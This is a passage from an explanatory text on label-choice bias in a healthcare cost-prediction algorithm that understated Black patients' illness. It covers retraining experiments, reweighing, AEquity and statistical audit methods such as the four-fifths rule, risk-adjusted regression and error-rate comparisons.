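A defender of the score can reply that the program existed partly to save money, so cost was the thing to predict, and the score predicted it accurately for both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues call the developer's choice reasonable, since reducing costs was at least part of the program's goal and the most expensive patients might benefit the most. The health system's contracts also rewarded it for keeping spending down. At one point the 2019 article describes such programs as targeting patients with high costs, and says that by this standard the results are largely inconsistent with bias.

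Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*, suggest different remedies depending on why developers predict cost. Developers who use cost as a stand-in for need should choose another outcome, such as the number of chronic diseases. Those who want to predict cost itself can keep it as the label and build a fairness requirement into the training objective.

The defense works for some uses of the score, such as helping an insurer set aside enough money for next year's bills. It is much weaker when the score is used to choose patients, even if the sole aim is to save money. High expected costs don't guarantee large savings, just as high risk doesn't guarantee a large benefit. For example, a patient awaiting an expensive planned operation will have high costs, but a nurse who coordinates appointments may not reduce them at all.

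According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care-management programs work mainly by preventing sudden crises that lead to very expensive treatment, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. A program that aimed to save money would therefore do better to predict avoidable costs, such as those from emergency visits and hospital stays. Black patients had more of both on average, and a model the team trained on avoidable costs put more Black patients in the highest-risk group than one trained on total costs. Total cost was therefore a doubtful label for saving money as well as for measuring illness.

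Accurate cost predictions don't resolve the objection, because a model can accurately predict the wrong thing. The *Playbook* compares the problem to *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a 1977 US Supreme Court case about a prison system's minimum height and weight for job applicants. The job required strength, but the prison system used size as a proxy instead of testing strength directly, and the rule discriminated against women. The Court ruled against it even though its aim was legitimate.

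Someone could still argue that the true aim was to lower total spending and that predicting total cost was the right way to pursue it. That disagreement is about values, so no calibration test can settle it. In the *Playbook*, Obermeyer and colleagues object that a cost label puts people who get health care ahead of people who need it. In *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making*, Abebe and Kasy (2021) argue more broadly that leading definitions of fairness legitimize inequalities that "merit" appears to justify, and they ask who has the power to choose an algorithm's objective.

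The case against this particular score doesn't depend on resolving the disagreement, because its stated goal was to identify patients with complex health needs.

### Should a model use race?

Leaving race out of the risk score did not keep it from understating Black patients' illness. Researchers disagree about whether health models should include race, though they mainly dispute its use in clinical tools that predict illness.

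Manski (2022), in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, argues that removing race from clinical risk assessments harms patients of all races. A doctor who knows the probability of illness given both the routine information about a patient and an additional fact, such as race, can always ignore that fact. Knowing it therefore can't lead to worse decisions, and it leads to better ones if the best treatment depends on it. For Manski, it doesn't matter whether race reflects biology or social conditions, or whether it causes the illness. Doctors use a family history of breast cancer without knowing how much of its predictive power comes from shared genes and how much from a shared environment.

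Critics point to tools in which including race made care worse. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine in the blood, and a common adjustment raised the estimate for Black patients by about 16%. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes how this made their kidneys appear healthier and delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants. A national task force of kidney specialists has since recommended an equation without race. Another score predicts whether a woman who has had a cesarean can give birth vaginally. It lowers the predicted chance of success for Black and Hispanic women because earlier studies found a correlation between race or ethnicity and success, although nobody understands the cause well. Chen and colleagues warn that including race so uncritically could worsen disparities in maternal deaths.

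Manski assumes that the predictions are accurate for the outcome that matters to the patient. This assumption fails when the label is cost. In the invented example, adding race to the health-only model makes its cost predictions exact, but it also lowers the score of a Black patient with four conditions from $9,000 to $8,000, which would move the patient further down the list.

The argument also assumes that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's. In a program with a fixed number of places, any new input that moves one patient above the threshold moves someone else below it. More accurate predictions of need could still allocate the places better overall, but not every patient would gain.

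In the *Playbook*, Obermeyer and colleagues argue that race may help a model predict its ideal target, but that a model predicting a biased proxy will be biased whatever its inputs, so developers should concentrate on the target. The advice about priorities is sound, but the claim about inputs is too strong. The health-only model in the table predicts a biased proxy and still ranks equally ill patients equally, because its inputs don't reveal which patients cost less to treat.

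## Retraining the model on other labels to find the cause

The spending gap explains how a cost label could make a score understate illness in Black patients, but it doesn't prove that the label caused the bias. The commercial score came from national data that the researchers did not have, and a peculiarity of those data might have produced the same result. To test the explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models that differed only in their labels and compared the patients each model ranked highest.

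### Changing only the label

In an experiment of this kind, new predictions become a tool for auditing an old one. The auditor keeps the patients, the inputs and the training method fixed, changes the label, and looks at who ends up above the threshold. Let R_C be a score trained on cost and R_H a score trained on health, with a threshold t that selects the same number of people under each. The test is whether

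P(A = Black | R_C > t) = P(A = Black | R_H > t).

If the two shares differ by more than chance can explain, the label caused the difference, because nothing else changed. The size of the effect depends on the inputs, since a cost label causes this harm only when the inputs help predict who costs less to treat. The difference doesn't show which label is better. To find out, the auditor has to check how well each model finds the patients the program aims to help.

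The team trained three models, each to predict one outcome for the coming year:

- total cost;
- avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays;
- health, measured by the number of chronic conditions that flared up.

Like the commercial score, all three models excluded race. The team trained them on a random two-thirds of the data and evaluated them only on the remaining third, called the holdout, so that memorizing the training records could not improve their results.

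The new total-cost model is the control. Comparing a new health model directly with the commercial score would mix the effect of the label with the effect of the training data, which is not trivial. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile of the commercial score but 14.1% of those above the 97th percentile of the new cost model, even though both models predicted the same outcome.

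### Similar accuracy, different patients

The table shows the share of each outcome that came from the 3% of patient-years each model ranked highest. For example, the 3% with the highest predicted total cost accounted for 16.5% of all spending in the holdout set.

| Label | Total costs captured | Avoidable costs captured | Chronic conditions captured | Black share of top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
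| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

For each label, the model trained on it did best, but the others did nearly as well. The gap between the best and worst model was 4.4 percentage points for total costs, 3.3 for avoidable costs and 4.3 for chronic conditions. The share of Black patients in the top group differed more between models, by up to 12.6 points. Black patients were about 1.2 times as likely as White patients to be in that group under the cost model, and about 2.7 times as likely under the health model.

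The top 3% of the holdout is roughly 1,000 patient-years, so 12.6 points is about 126 places. A list can change by that much and keep most of its members, so its total costs or illnesses stay fairly similar. That is how the Black share could nearly double while the accuracy figures moved so little. A developer who compared labels only on overall accuracy could easily have missed the effect on Black patients.

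Obermeyer and colleagues call the models' performance notably similar, which slightly overstates the similarity. Patients on the health model's list had 14.8% of the chronic conditions, 41% more than the 10.5% among patients on the cost model's list. The choice of label therefore affected how well the models found sick patients in general, as well as the racial make-up of the list.

The figures are also relevant to the argument that a program meant to save money should predict cost. When the label changed from total cost to chronic conditions, the high-risk group's share of avoidable costs fell only from 18.7% to 18.2%. Its share of total costs fell much more, but much of that spending is outside a care manager's control. A health system whose main goal is to prevent expensive crises would do best with the avoidable-cost label, which also raised the group's share of Black patients to 21.0%.

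The number of chronic conditions serves here as both a label and the measure of health, which gives the health model an advantage on that measure. If doctors miss more illness in one group than in another, the health model will reproduce the error, and this comparison won't reveal it.

### Why the retrained model fell short of the simulation

The health model's 26.7% is far below the swap simulation's 46.5%. The increase from the commercial score's 17.7% is less than a third of the increase in the simulation. That fraction doesn't measure how much of the bias the new label removed, because the simulation relied on illnesses that nobody could fully forecast and made swaps in only one direction.

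Those two features alone can produce a large rise. Suppose a fair score is used to fill 100 places, and it selects 75 White and 25 Black patients. Over the year, 20 of the White patients turn out healthier than predicted, and 20 Black patients just below the threshold unexpectedly fall ill. Replacing the first group with the second would raise the Black share from 25% to 45%, even though the original score was unbiased.

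An auditor can't tell from the share of Black patients how much bias remains in the health model. To find out, the auditor would have to repeat the calibration test on the new score.

### Did doctors make up for the score?

A biased score would do less harm if doctors noticed its errors. They had the chance to, because the health system referred every patient above the 55th percentile to them. To see what difference the doctors made, Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who enrolled with those selected by four simulated methods of filling the same number of places.

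| Who gets the places | Black share | Share of all costs | Share of all chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who actually enrolled | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Random patients at each score level | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Patients with the most predicted conditions at each score level | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Patients with the highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Patients with the most predicted conditions | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

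The two "at each score level" simulations keep the real enrollment rate for each percentile of the commercial score and change only which patients in that percentile get the places. The random version represents a doctor who follows the score and ignores everything else about the patient, including race.

Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but far less than a different label would have. The comparison with a different label is well supported. The evidence that doctors corrected any of the bias is the difference between 19.2% and 18.3%, which is well within the range of chance (P = 0.83). The article's table of patient characteristics also gives the Black share of the program as 18.2% instead of 19.2%, which would eliminate the difference. The data are therefore consistent with doctors having made no correction.

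The enrolled patients also did not have more chronic conditions than randomly chosen patients with similar scores. Doctors may have considered things that a count of illnesses doesn't capture, such as a patient's willingness to take part or chance of benefiting. Administrative rules also affected who could enroll, and the simulations don't include them. The comparison therefore describes the whole enrollment process and isn't a fair test of doctors' judgment alone.

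The third row of the table suggests a practical remedy. If a health system kept the commercial score but used a prediction of health to choose among patients with similar scores, Black patients would hold 26.9% of the places, nearly the same share as if it dropped the score. The selected patients would also have almost twice as much chronic illness as those actually selected. The health system could do this without waiting for the developer to change its product.

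### The developer's replication and a combined label

The experiments at the hospital used models that the researchers had built. The developer's replication on its own national data gives more direct evidence about the commercial product. Among the 3,695,943 patients in that data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same risk scores. Because this total depends on how many Black patients the data included, it can't be compared with the gap of one condition per patient at the hospital's upper threshold.

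The researchers and the developer then replaced future cost as the label with an index that combined a prediction of health with a prediction of cost. They kept the product's existing sample, inputs and training process, again without race. The excess fell by 84%, from 48,772 conditions to 7,758. Since only the label changed, this is the strongest evidence that the label caused most of the problem in the commercial score.

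One would expect some excess from a label that still includes cost. In the invented example of label choice bias, a condition costs $2,500 in a White patient and $2,000 in a Black patient, and the health-only model predicts $2,250 for both. Averaging the health-only and cost predictions gives an index of $2,375 per condition for White patients and $2,125 for Black patients. At the same index value, Black patients have about 12% more conditions than White patients, compared with 25% under the cost score. Giving health more weight would shrink the excess further.

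It is unclear whether the developer ever put the new label into its product. In the 2019 article, Obermeyer and colleagues described an unpaid collaboration with the developer and hoped to include the improvements in a future round of development. Scientific American reported that year that the two sides were working together. *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (Obermeyer, 2024) is testimony to the US Senate Finance Committee, in which Obermeyer said that "many of the biased algorithms we studied remain in use today." He added that many products that predict cost still claimed to predict health risks or health needs. But he was describing a family of algorithms and did not name the one from the 2019 study, so his testimony doesn't establish whether that product changed.

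At least one other company, the actuarial firm Milliman (2020), tested two of its own risk models for Medicare patients using the 2019 study's definition of bias and found no indication of it. This result is plausible because the models rely on diagnoses, which probably reveal less about a patient's past spending than detailed bills do. But Milliman has an interest in finding no bias, and such a test is easy to pass if it measures illness with the same diagnoses that the model takes as inputs.

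### The same pattern in a national survey

The hospital and the developer had data only on insured people. Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, looked for the same pattern in a federal survey that represents the US civilian population outside institutions. The survey interviews each household five times over two years. The researchers used people's health and demographic details from the first year to predict who would be among the most expensive 10% in the second. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, on people surveyed in 2014 and 2015, and tested it on a new group surveyed in 2015 and 2016.

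They then trained a second version after reweighing the data. This technique leaves every label as it is but gives some people more influence on the model than others. The weight for a high-cost person is

P(high cost) / P(high cost | race).

In the training data, 6.8% of Black people and 10.6% of White people were in the most expensive tenth. A high-cost Black person therefore gets a weight of about 10 / 6.8 = 1.5, and a high-cost White person about 10 / 10.6 = 0.94. People without high costs get weights in the same way, so race and high cost are unrelated in the weighted data.

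| People whom the model selected | White, original | Black, original | White, reweighed | Black, reweighed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of group selected | 10.7% | 6.8% | 9.9% | 11.0% |
| Major long-term conditions | 4.89 | 5.18 | 4.96 | 4.84 |
| Self-rated physical health (1 = excellent, 5 = poor) | 3.55 | 3.90 | 3.58 | 3.62 |
| Emergency visits in second year | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Nights in hospital in second year | 1.32 | 2.58 | 1.41 | 2.33 |
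| Cost in second year | $17,800 | $16,200 | $18,400 | $16,200 |

The original model selected a smaller share of Black people than of White people, and the Black people it selected were sicker and cost less than the White people it selected. In the survey, Black people had much lower average costs than White people ($4,000 against $5,900 in 2016), whereas at the hospital Black patients had higher average costs. The survey includes people with no insurance or regular doctor, which may explain why the spending gap was large enough to reduce the share of Black people selected.

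This analysis is weaker evidence about the cause than the experiments at the hospital, because Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy never trained a model on a health label. Their model also used race as an input, though not past spending, income or employment, so it could have picked up the lower spending on Black people directly. The analysis does show that an ordinary cost model reproduces the pattern in public data from across the country.

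Reweighing narrowed most of the gaps, but the selected Black people still spent 65% more nights in hospital than the selected White people. It also slightly reduced balanced accuracy, the average of the model's success rates for high-cost people and for everyone else, from just under 73% to a little over 71%.

Reweighing is also questionable in principle, because it pushes the model towards selecting equal shares of each group, which is appropriate only if the groups have equal needs. At the hospital, Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions on average, so equal shares would still have left many of them out. Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy say that measures of health would be preferable, but they offer reweighing because much of the industry still focuses on expense.

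### When a simpler cost model finds sicker patients

A developer who can't change the label can still change the inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues reversed the design of the 2019 experiment by training two models on the same cost label with different inputs, using the synthetic version of the hospital's data.

Their complex model had 150 inputs, covering current health, past spending, age, sex and race. The simple model had 128, all about current health. The researchers filled hypothetical programs of various sizes with the patients who had the highest predicted costs, and counted how many had at least three chronic diseases the following year. At every size, the simple model selected more of these high-need patients and more Black patients.

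Since the simple model dropped 22 inputs at once, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from removing past spending and how much from removing race or age. A formula in the same paper explains how removing information can help at all. Let X be the inputs that both models use and Z the extra ones. The simple prediction is R₁ = E[C | X] and the complex one is R₂ = E[C | X, Z]. If H is the true target, expressed on the same scale as cost, then the formula can be written as

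E[(R₂ − H)²] − E[(R₁ − H)²] = E[Var(R₂ | X)] − 2 E[Cov(R₂, H | X)].

The left side is the complex model's average squared error minus the simple model's, so a positive value means the extra inputs increase the error. The first term on the right, which is never negative, measures how much those inputs spread out the predictions for people with the same X. The second term measures whether the spread follows real differences in need.

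The extra inputs therefore help only if the covariance is more than half the variance. This means that for each $1 they add to a person's predicted cost, that person's need must be more than 50 cents higher on average. When the label's errors are purely random, need is higher by the full dollar, which is why Zanger-Tishler and colleagues find that extra inputs help in that case. If need is the same or lower, the extra inputs always do harm.

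The invented patients with four conditions illustrate the harmful case. Suppose half are White, half are Black, and each needs care worth $9,000. A model that uses only their conditions predicts $9,000 for everyone. Adding last year's spending changes the predictions to $10,000 for the White patients and $8,000 for the Black patients. The average squared error rises from zero to 1,000², all of it from the first term, because need doesn't vary among these patients.

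A developer who has only a cost label can't compute the formula, because it includes H. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small group of people and using that group to choose the inputs, even if the group is too small to train a model on.

When nobody can measure the target, the choice of inputs depends on an assumption. The researchers showed this with 25,918 felony arrests from one US county. One model predicted future arrests from a person's age and past arrests, and another also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Because nobody knows how many offenses people committed, the researchers simulated offending under different assumptions. Leaving out the area gave better predictions of offending if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend again than others of the same age and arrest record, while including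 the area gave better predictions if they were sufficiently more likely to offend again.

The formula is also about squared error, while a care-management program needs only a good ranking. The test with the 128 inputs suggests that the same reasoning can apply to rankings, but it is a single example with artificial records.

### Comparing labels on a small sample

Retraining a model on several labels takes a lot of data. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, propose AEquity, a method for comparing candidate labels much earlier, on a small sample. It assumes that a good label should pick out similar kinds of patients from each group. If Black patients have to be much sicker than White patients to count as high-risk, the two sets of high-risk patients will differ.

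The method measures that difference as follows:

1. Take a small sample with equal numbers of Black and White patients, and use one candidate label to divide them into high-risk and low-risk.
2. For each race within a risk group, train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record and then tries to reconstruct it.
3. Record how quickly the reconstruction error falls as the network gets more records, and convert the curve into an estimate of how many records it needs to learn that group. The result is on a logarithmic scale, where one unit means twice as many records.
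4. Compare the estimates for the two races, repeat the procedure for the other labels, and choose the label with the smallest gap.

Gulamali and colleagues used 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, to retrain the network on each of the three labels from the 2019 experiments. Among high-risk patients, the gap between the races was 0.47 for total cost (95% interval 0.36 to 0.52), meaning the network needed about 39% more records for one race than for the other. Avoidable cost also produced a significant gap. For active chronic conditions, the interval ran from −0.04 to 0.16, so the gap could be zero. Among low-risk patients, all three labels produced significant gaps, the smallest being for chronic conditions.

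The method gave the same result as the full experiment with far fewer patients, but in a case where the answer was already known. Its measure is also quite indirect. Two groups of patients can be equally easy for a network to learn without being equally ill, and one group can be harder to learn than the other for reasons unrelated to a bad label.

In a second test in the same paper, the researchers used data on 400 people from a national health survey to compare two labels, death within one year and death within five years. The gap between Black and White people was 1.00 with the one-year label and 0.60 with the five-year label, so they preferred the five-year label. But both labels record deaths, and neither is obviously a worse record. The gap may be larger at one year only because early deaths are rarer and have more varied causes.

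AEquity is also limited to the labels an auditor supplies. If every candidate misrepresents need, the one with the smallest gap may still be a poor label. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that finding a better one takes medical expertise and can be slow and expensive.

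## Tests that compare decisions between groups

Obermeyer and colleagues could check the 2019 score against what later happened to the patients. Auditors usually have much less data. They may know only whom a system selected, each person's group, and a few background variables, so they compare the system's decisions between groups. The results depend heavily on how they compare them, and several standard methods would have missed the bias in the 2019 score.

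In what follows, D = 1 means that the system selects a person and D = 0 that it does not.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its members whom the system selects, P(D = 1 | A = a). The impact ratio is one group's rate divided by another's. In an example from Raghavan and Kim (2026), 67% of Black applicants and 90% of White applicants receive a benefit, so the impact ratio is 67/90, or about 74%.

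US hiring guidelines apply a rule of thumb to this ratio. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and generally don't treat a rate above that threshold that way (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Smaller differences can still count if they are both statistically and practically significant. The rule is therefore a rough screen, not a definition of discrimination, but Raghavan and Kim observe that people trying to build fair models often cite it as a measure of legal compliance. The guidelines may not last, because the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of the employment statute, and the National Law Review reported a plan to rescind part of them.

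We can calculate the ratio for the care-management score from the 2019 figures. The top 3% of the sample was about 3,000 patient-years, and 17.7% of these belonged to Black patients.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| All patient-years | 11,929 | 88,080 |
| Above the 97th percentile | about 531 | about 2,469 |
| Selection rate | 4.4% | 2.8% |

The impact ratio is about 1.6 in Black patients' favor. An auditor who looked only for a shortfall of Black patients would have cleared the score. The four-fifths rule compares each group with the one that has the highest rate, and the White rate is only 63% of the Black rate. Taken literally, the rule would have raised a suspicion of bias against White patients. (It applies to employment, so this is only an illustration.)

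Obermeyer and colleagues also retrained models on other labels. Under the new cost model, the White selection rate was about 82% of the Black rate, which passes the four-fifths rule. Under the chronic-conditions model, it was about 37%, which fails. An auditor who relied on the rule would have approved the cost model and rejected the chronic-conditions model, although the chronic-conditions model found sicker patients. The rule doesn't account for how ill each group is, and Black patients at this hospital were sicker on average.

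The ratio also depends on whether the auditor compares selection rates or rejection rates. The score left 95.6% of Black and 97.2% of White patient-years below the threshold, a ratio of 0.98. When a program selects 3% of patients, a gap of 1.6 percentage points has a large effect on the ratio of selection rates but barely affects the ratio of rejection rates.

The raw comparison is still worth making, because it needs very little data and nobody can hide a gap by choosing convenient variables to adjust for. The history of discrimination law shows that such manipulation is a real risk.

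### Adjusting for other variables

Groups can have different selection rates because their members differ in ways that properly affect the decision. The usual response is a regression, which estimates the difference between groups among people who are alike on a set of control variables X. For a yes-or-no decision, the standard form is

log [P(D = 1 | A, X) / P(D = 0 | A, X)] = α + βA + γX,

where A is 1 for a Black person and 0 for a White person. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of selection. The coefficient β is the gap between Black and White people with the same X, and e^β expresses it as a ratio of odds. Auditors commonly read a β that differs clearly from zero as evidence of discrimination.

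*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes two opposite ways these tests can go wrong. An invented group of 200 patients illustrates both. As in the earlier examples, each condition costs $2,500 a year in a White patient and $2,000 in a Black patient.

| Chronic conditions | White patients | Black patients | Past cost if White | Past cost if Black |
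|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 30 | $7,500 | $6,000 |
| 4 | 20 | 30 | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 40 | $12,500 | $10,000 |

Suppose a program admits all patients with at least four conditions and no others, which means it takes 30% of the White patients and 70% of the Black patients. The raw gap is 40 percentage points, but it disappears when an auditor compares patients with the same number of conditions, because the program treats equally ill patients identically. The raw comparison has omitted-variable bias. It shows a false gap because it leaves out the number of conditions, which properly affects the decision.

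Now suppose that the program admits everyone whose past cost was at least $10,000. It still takes 30% of the White patients but only 40% of the Black ones. The auditor's finding now depends entirely on the controls:

- With no controls, the Black selection rate is 10 points higher.
- Controlling for the number of conditions, it is 25 points lower on average, because the program admits every White patient with four conditions and no Black patient with four.
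- Controlling for past cost, there is no gap, because everyone with the same past cost gets the same decision.

The last result is an example of included-variable bias, a term that Jung and colleagues take from the legal scholar Ian Ayres. Black patients are at a disadvantage here because of past cost, so holding past cost constant hides the disadvantage. Adding the number of conditions as a second control wouldn't bring the gap back, since past cost already determines every decision.

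Ayres illustrated the point with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement excluded many Black employees and had little to do with job performance. A regression that controlled for having a diploma would have made the racial gap look smaller, even though the diploma requirement was the policy the Court had to judge.

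It isn't always obvious which controls belong in the regression. Jung and colleagues mention zip codes, which partly stand in for race because American neighborhoods are segregated, but may also carry information relevant to a decision. The test therefore risks omitted-variable bias without them and included-variable bias with them. Ayres proposed including such variables but capping their influence at a level the auditor can justify. This is reasonable but would be hard to do, because auditors would have to defend each cap.

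### Adjusting only for risk

Jung and colleagues replace the long list of controls with a single one, the estimated probability of the outcome that is supposed to justify the decision. Their method, risk-adjusted regression, has three steps:

1. Estimate each person's risk μ from all the available information, including race. In a decision about whether to search someone for a weapon, μ is the probability that a search would find one.
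2. Regress the decision on group membership and μ alone: P(D = 1 | A, μ) = logit⁻¹(θ_A + g(μ)). Here logit⁻¹ converts log-odds into a probability, g is a flexible curve, and θ_A is the gap between groups at equal risk.
3. Test how far the result would change if the decision-makers had relied on something the data don't record.

The first step includes race because leaving it out can distort the estimates of risk. Leaving out sex, for example, would overstate women's risk of reoffending, because women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records. The first step also includes the variables that cause included-variable bias, but they affect the estimates only as far as they help predict the outcome. In the example of the 200 patients, past cost would not affect μ, because it does not help predict illness once the number of conditions is known.

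The researchers applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. An officer who suspects that a stopped person has a weapon may frisk them, which means patting down their outer clothing. Officers frisked 44% of the White pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians.

| Controls | Odds of a frisk, Black relative to White | Odds of a frisk, Hispanic relative to White |
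|---|---|---|
| None | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk only | about 2.0 | about 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | about 2.0 | about 1.6 |

Controlling for everything shrinks the gap because some of the recorded reasons, such as "furtive movements," are related to race but predict weapons poorly. Controlling for risk alone makes the gap larger than in the raw rates because stopped White pedestrians were more likely to be armed (2.7%, compared with 1.5% of Black and 1.7% of Hispanic pedestrians). Based on risk alone, officers should have frisked White pedestrians more often.

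The regression with every control is still useful for measuring the direct effect of race on decisions, which differs from the disparity among people of equal risk. Jung and colleagues simulated 10 million stops in which the frisk decision never used race directly, and that regression correctly showed almost no direct effect of race. But among people of equal risk, the simulated officers frisked Black pedestrians at 1.6 times the odds for White pedestrians, and the risk-adjusted regression recovered this figure almost exactly. US law similarly distinguishes disparate treatment, which concerns intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, which concerns unjustified harm to a group regardless of intent.

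The weakest part of the method is the estimate of risk. Police find out whether someone has a weapon only by frisking them, so the model has to learn from people who were frisked, and officers may have noticed things about those people that they did not record. To test whether this could explain the gaps between groups, Jung and colleagues assumed that an unrecorded factor tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. The gaps remained. They chose that size for the factor by deleting 20 important variables from the simulated data and checking that their margin of error still covered the true answer.

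A single coefficient can also hide a disparity that reverses as risk changes. Officers frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people among low-risk pedestrians, but less often among high-risk pedestrians. Whether the police treated one group worse overall depends on how the auditor averages over levels of risk, and Jung and colleagues know of no legal ruling that settles the question.

Frisks suit this method unusually well because their purpose is clear and the outcome is easy to record. For the care-management score, the method would reveal the gap if μ measured future illness, but not if it measured future cost. Risk adjustment settles which controls to use, but the auditor still has to choose the right label.

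### Error rates

Another approach is to compare how often a system makes each kind of mistake. Let Y = 1 mean that a person really does need what the system allocates. The false negative rate is the share of those people whom the system leaves out, and the false positive rate is the share of everyone else whom it selects:

- false negative rate = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, A);
- false positive rate = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A).

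In the example of the 200 patients, suppose need means having at least four chronic conditions. The program that admits by past cost misses none of the 30 White patients in need but 30 of the 70 Black patients in need, a false negative rate of 43%, so comparing the two groups' rates reveals the bias. If the auditor instead defines need as a cost of at least $10,000, both false negative rates are zero and the comparison does not reveal the bias.

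Error rates have a further difficulty, which remains even when the outcome is right and the predictions are accurate. Take two invented groups and a rule that screens anyone with at least a 2% risk of cancer. The first group has 1,000 people with a 1% risk and 1,000 with a 5% risk. On average 60 of them have cancer, and the rule misses the 10 in the low-risk half, or 17%. The second group has 3,000 people with a 1% risk and 1,000 with a 5% risk. Now 80 have cancer and the rule misses 30 of them, or 38%. The threshold is the same and every risk estimate is correct. The error rates differ only because more of the second group's cancers occur in people at low risk. (Tests that compare outcomes between groups run into a related problem, called inframarginality.)

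Coots and colleagues argue from cases like this that equalizing error rates or decision rates across groups can harm the people it is meant to protect. Their main example is CT screening for lung cancer. A scan can catch a cancer early, but it also takes time and money, causes worry, and sometimes leads to a needless biopsy with complications. The expected benefits and drawbacks balance at a cancer risk of about 2%. The researchers used a published model to estimate the risk of each participant in the National Lung Screening Trial.

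| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a risk above 2% | 62% | 74% | 36% | 35% |
| Threshold needed to screen 62% of each group | 2% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| False negative rate with a 2% threshold | 13% | 10% | 44% | 28% |
| Threshold needed for a false negative rate of about 15% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 1.3% |

Equalizing screening rates would mean refusing a scan to a Black patient with a 2.4% risk, who could expect to benefit from it, and recommending one to a Hispanic patient with a 1.5% risk, who could expect to be worse off. The threshold for White patients would not change. Equalizing false negative rates would move the threshold away from 2% for all four groups, though only slightly for White patients.

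*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) shows the same pattern in diabetes screening, using survey data on 18,000 Americans. Screening makes sense above a risk of about 1.5%, which 93% of Asian patients and 76% of White patients exceed. Screening the riskiest 85% of every group would raise the threshold to about 2.5% for Asian patients and lower it to about 1% for White patients. Equal screening rates would therefore withhold tests from some patients in the group most likely to need them.

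According to Coots and colleagues, supporters of equal rates want groups to share the benefits and burdens of algorithmic decisions equally. That aim alone doesn't answer the objection, because a person who loses a useful scan gains nothing when other groups lose them at the same rate. But the objection relies on assumptions that supporters can fairly question.

The argument against equalizing error rates assumes that the risk estimates are accurate for every group. The official US screening criteria use only age and smoking history. Researchers found that these criteria missed a larger share of lung cancers among Black people than among White people, and some proposed looser smoking criteria as a result. Under the risk model in the table, Black patients have the lowest false negative rate of the four groups. So the gap under the official criteria probably arose because those criteria were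 too crude to identify many Black people at high risk. A gap in error rates can therefore be a good reason to investigate, even if equal error rates would be a bad target.

When the label is biased, moving the threshold can be the right correction. In the invented program that admits by past cost, lowering the threshold to $8,000 for Black patients would admit the 30 it had wrongly left out. Judging by cost would wrongly class these patients as low risk. With the lower threshold, the false negative rates would be equal, and the program would admit exactly the people with at least four conditions. Coots and colleagues discuss biased labels separately, and their lung cancer calculation assumes that the estimated risks are correct.

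The objection also assumes that there is room for everyone who would benefit. A CT scan can go to anyone above the threshold, but a care-management program has a fixed number of places, so equalizing rates moves places from one group to another. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a simulated city that has $10,000 to spend on rides to court for people who might otherwise miss a hearing. Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. Spending the money to maximize attendance yields 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving them half the rides yields 710 extra appearances. The researchers say that neither choice is the correct one, and a city could reasonably decide that a more even allocation is worth 20 more missed hearings.

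On balance, Coots and colleagues are right that equal error rates are a poor general requirement. Their argument is strongest for screening tests with well-measured outcomes and no shortage of places, but the care-management score was used where outcomes were not well measured and places were limited.

### Changing only the stated attribute

An auditor with access to the system itself can run an experiment. The auditor submits the same case twice, changes only the stated race, and sees whether the output moves. If f is the system and x is everything else about the case, the system passes when

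f(x, Black) = f(x, White) for every x.

Researchers compared decisions between groups before machine learning existed. In a 2004 field experiment on hiring, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan compared how employers responded to applications with names such as Emily and Lakisha. Because the applications were otherwise comparable, the researchers didn't have to choose controls or worry about omitted variables.

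The care-management score would have passed this test because race was not among its inputs, so there was nothing to change. The hypothetical program that admits people by past cost also passes. The test detects only direct use of a stated attribute, but in both cases the disadvantage came through spending.

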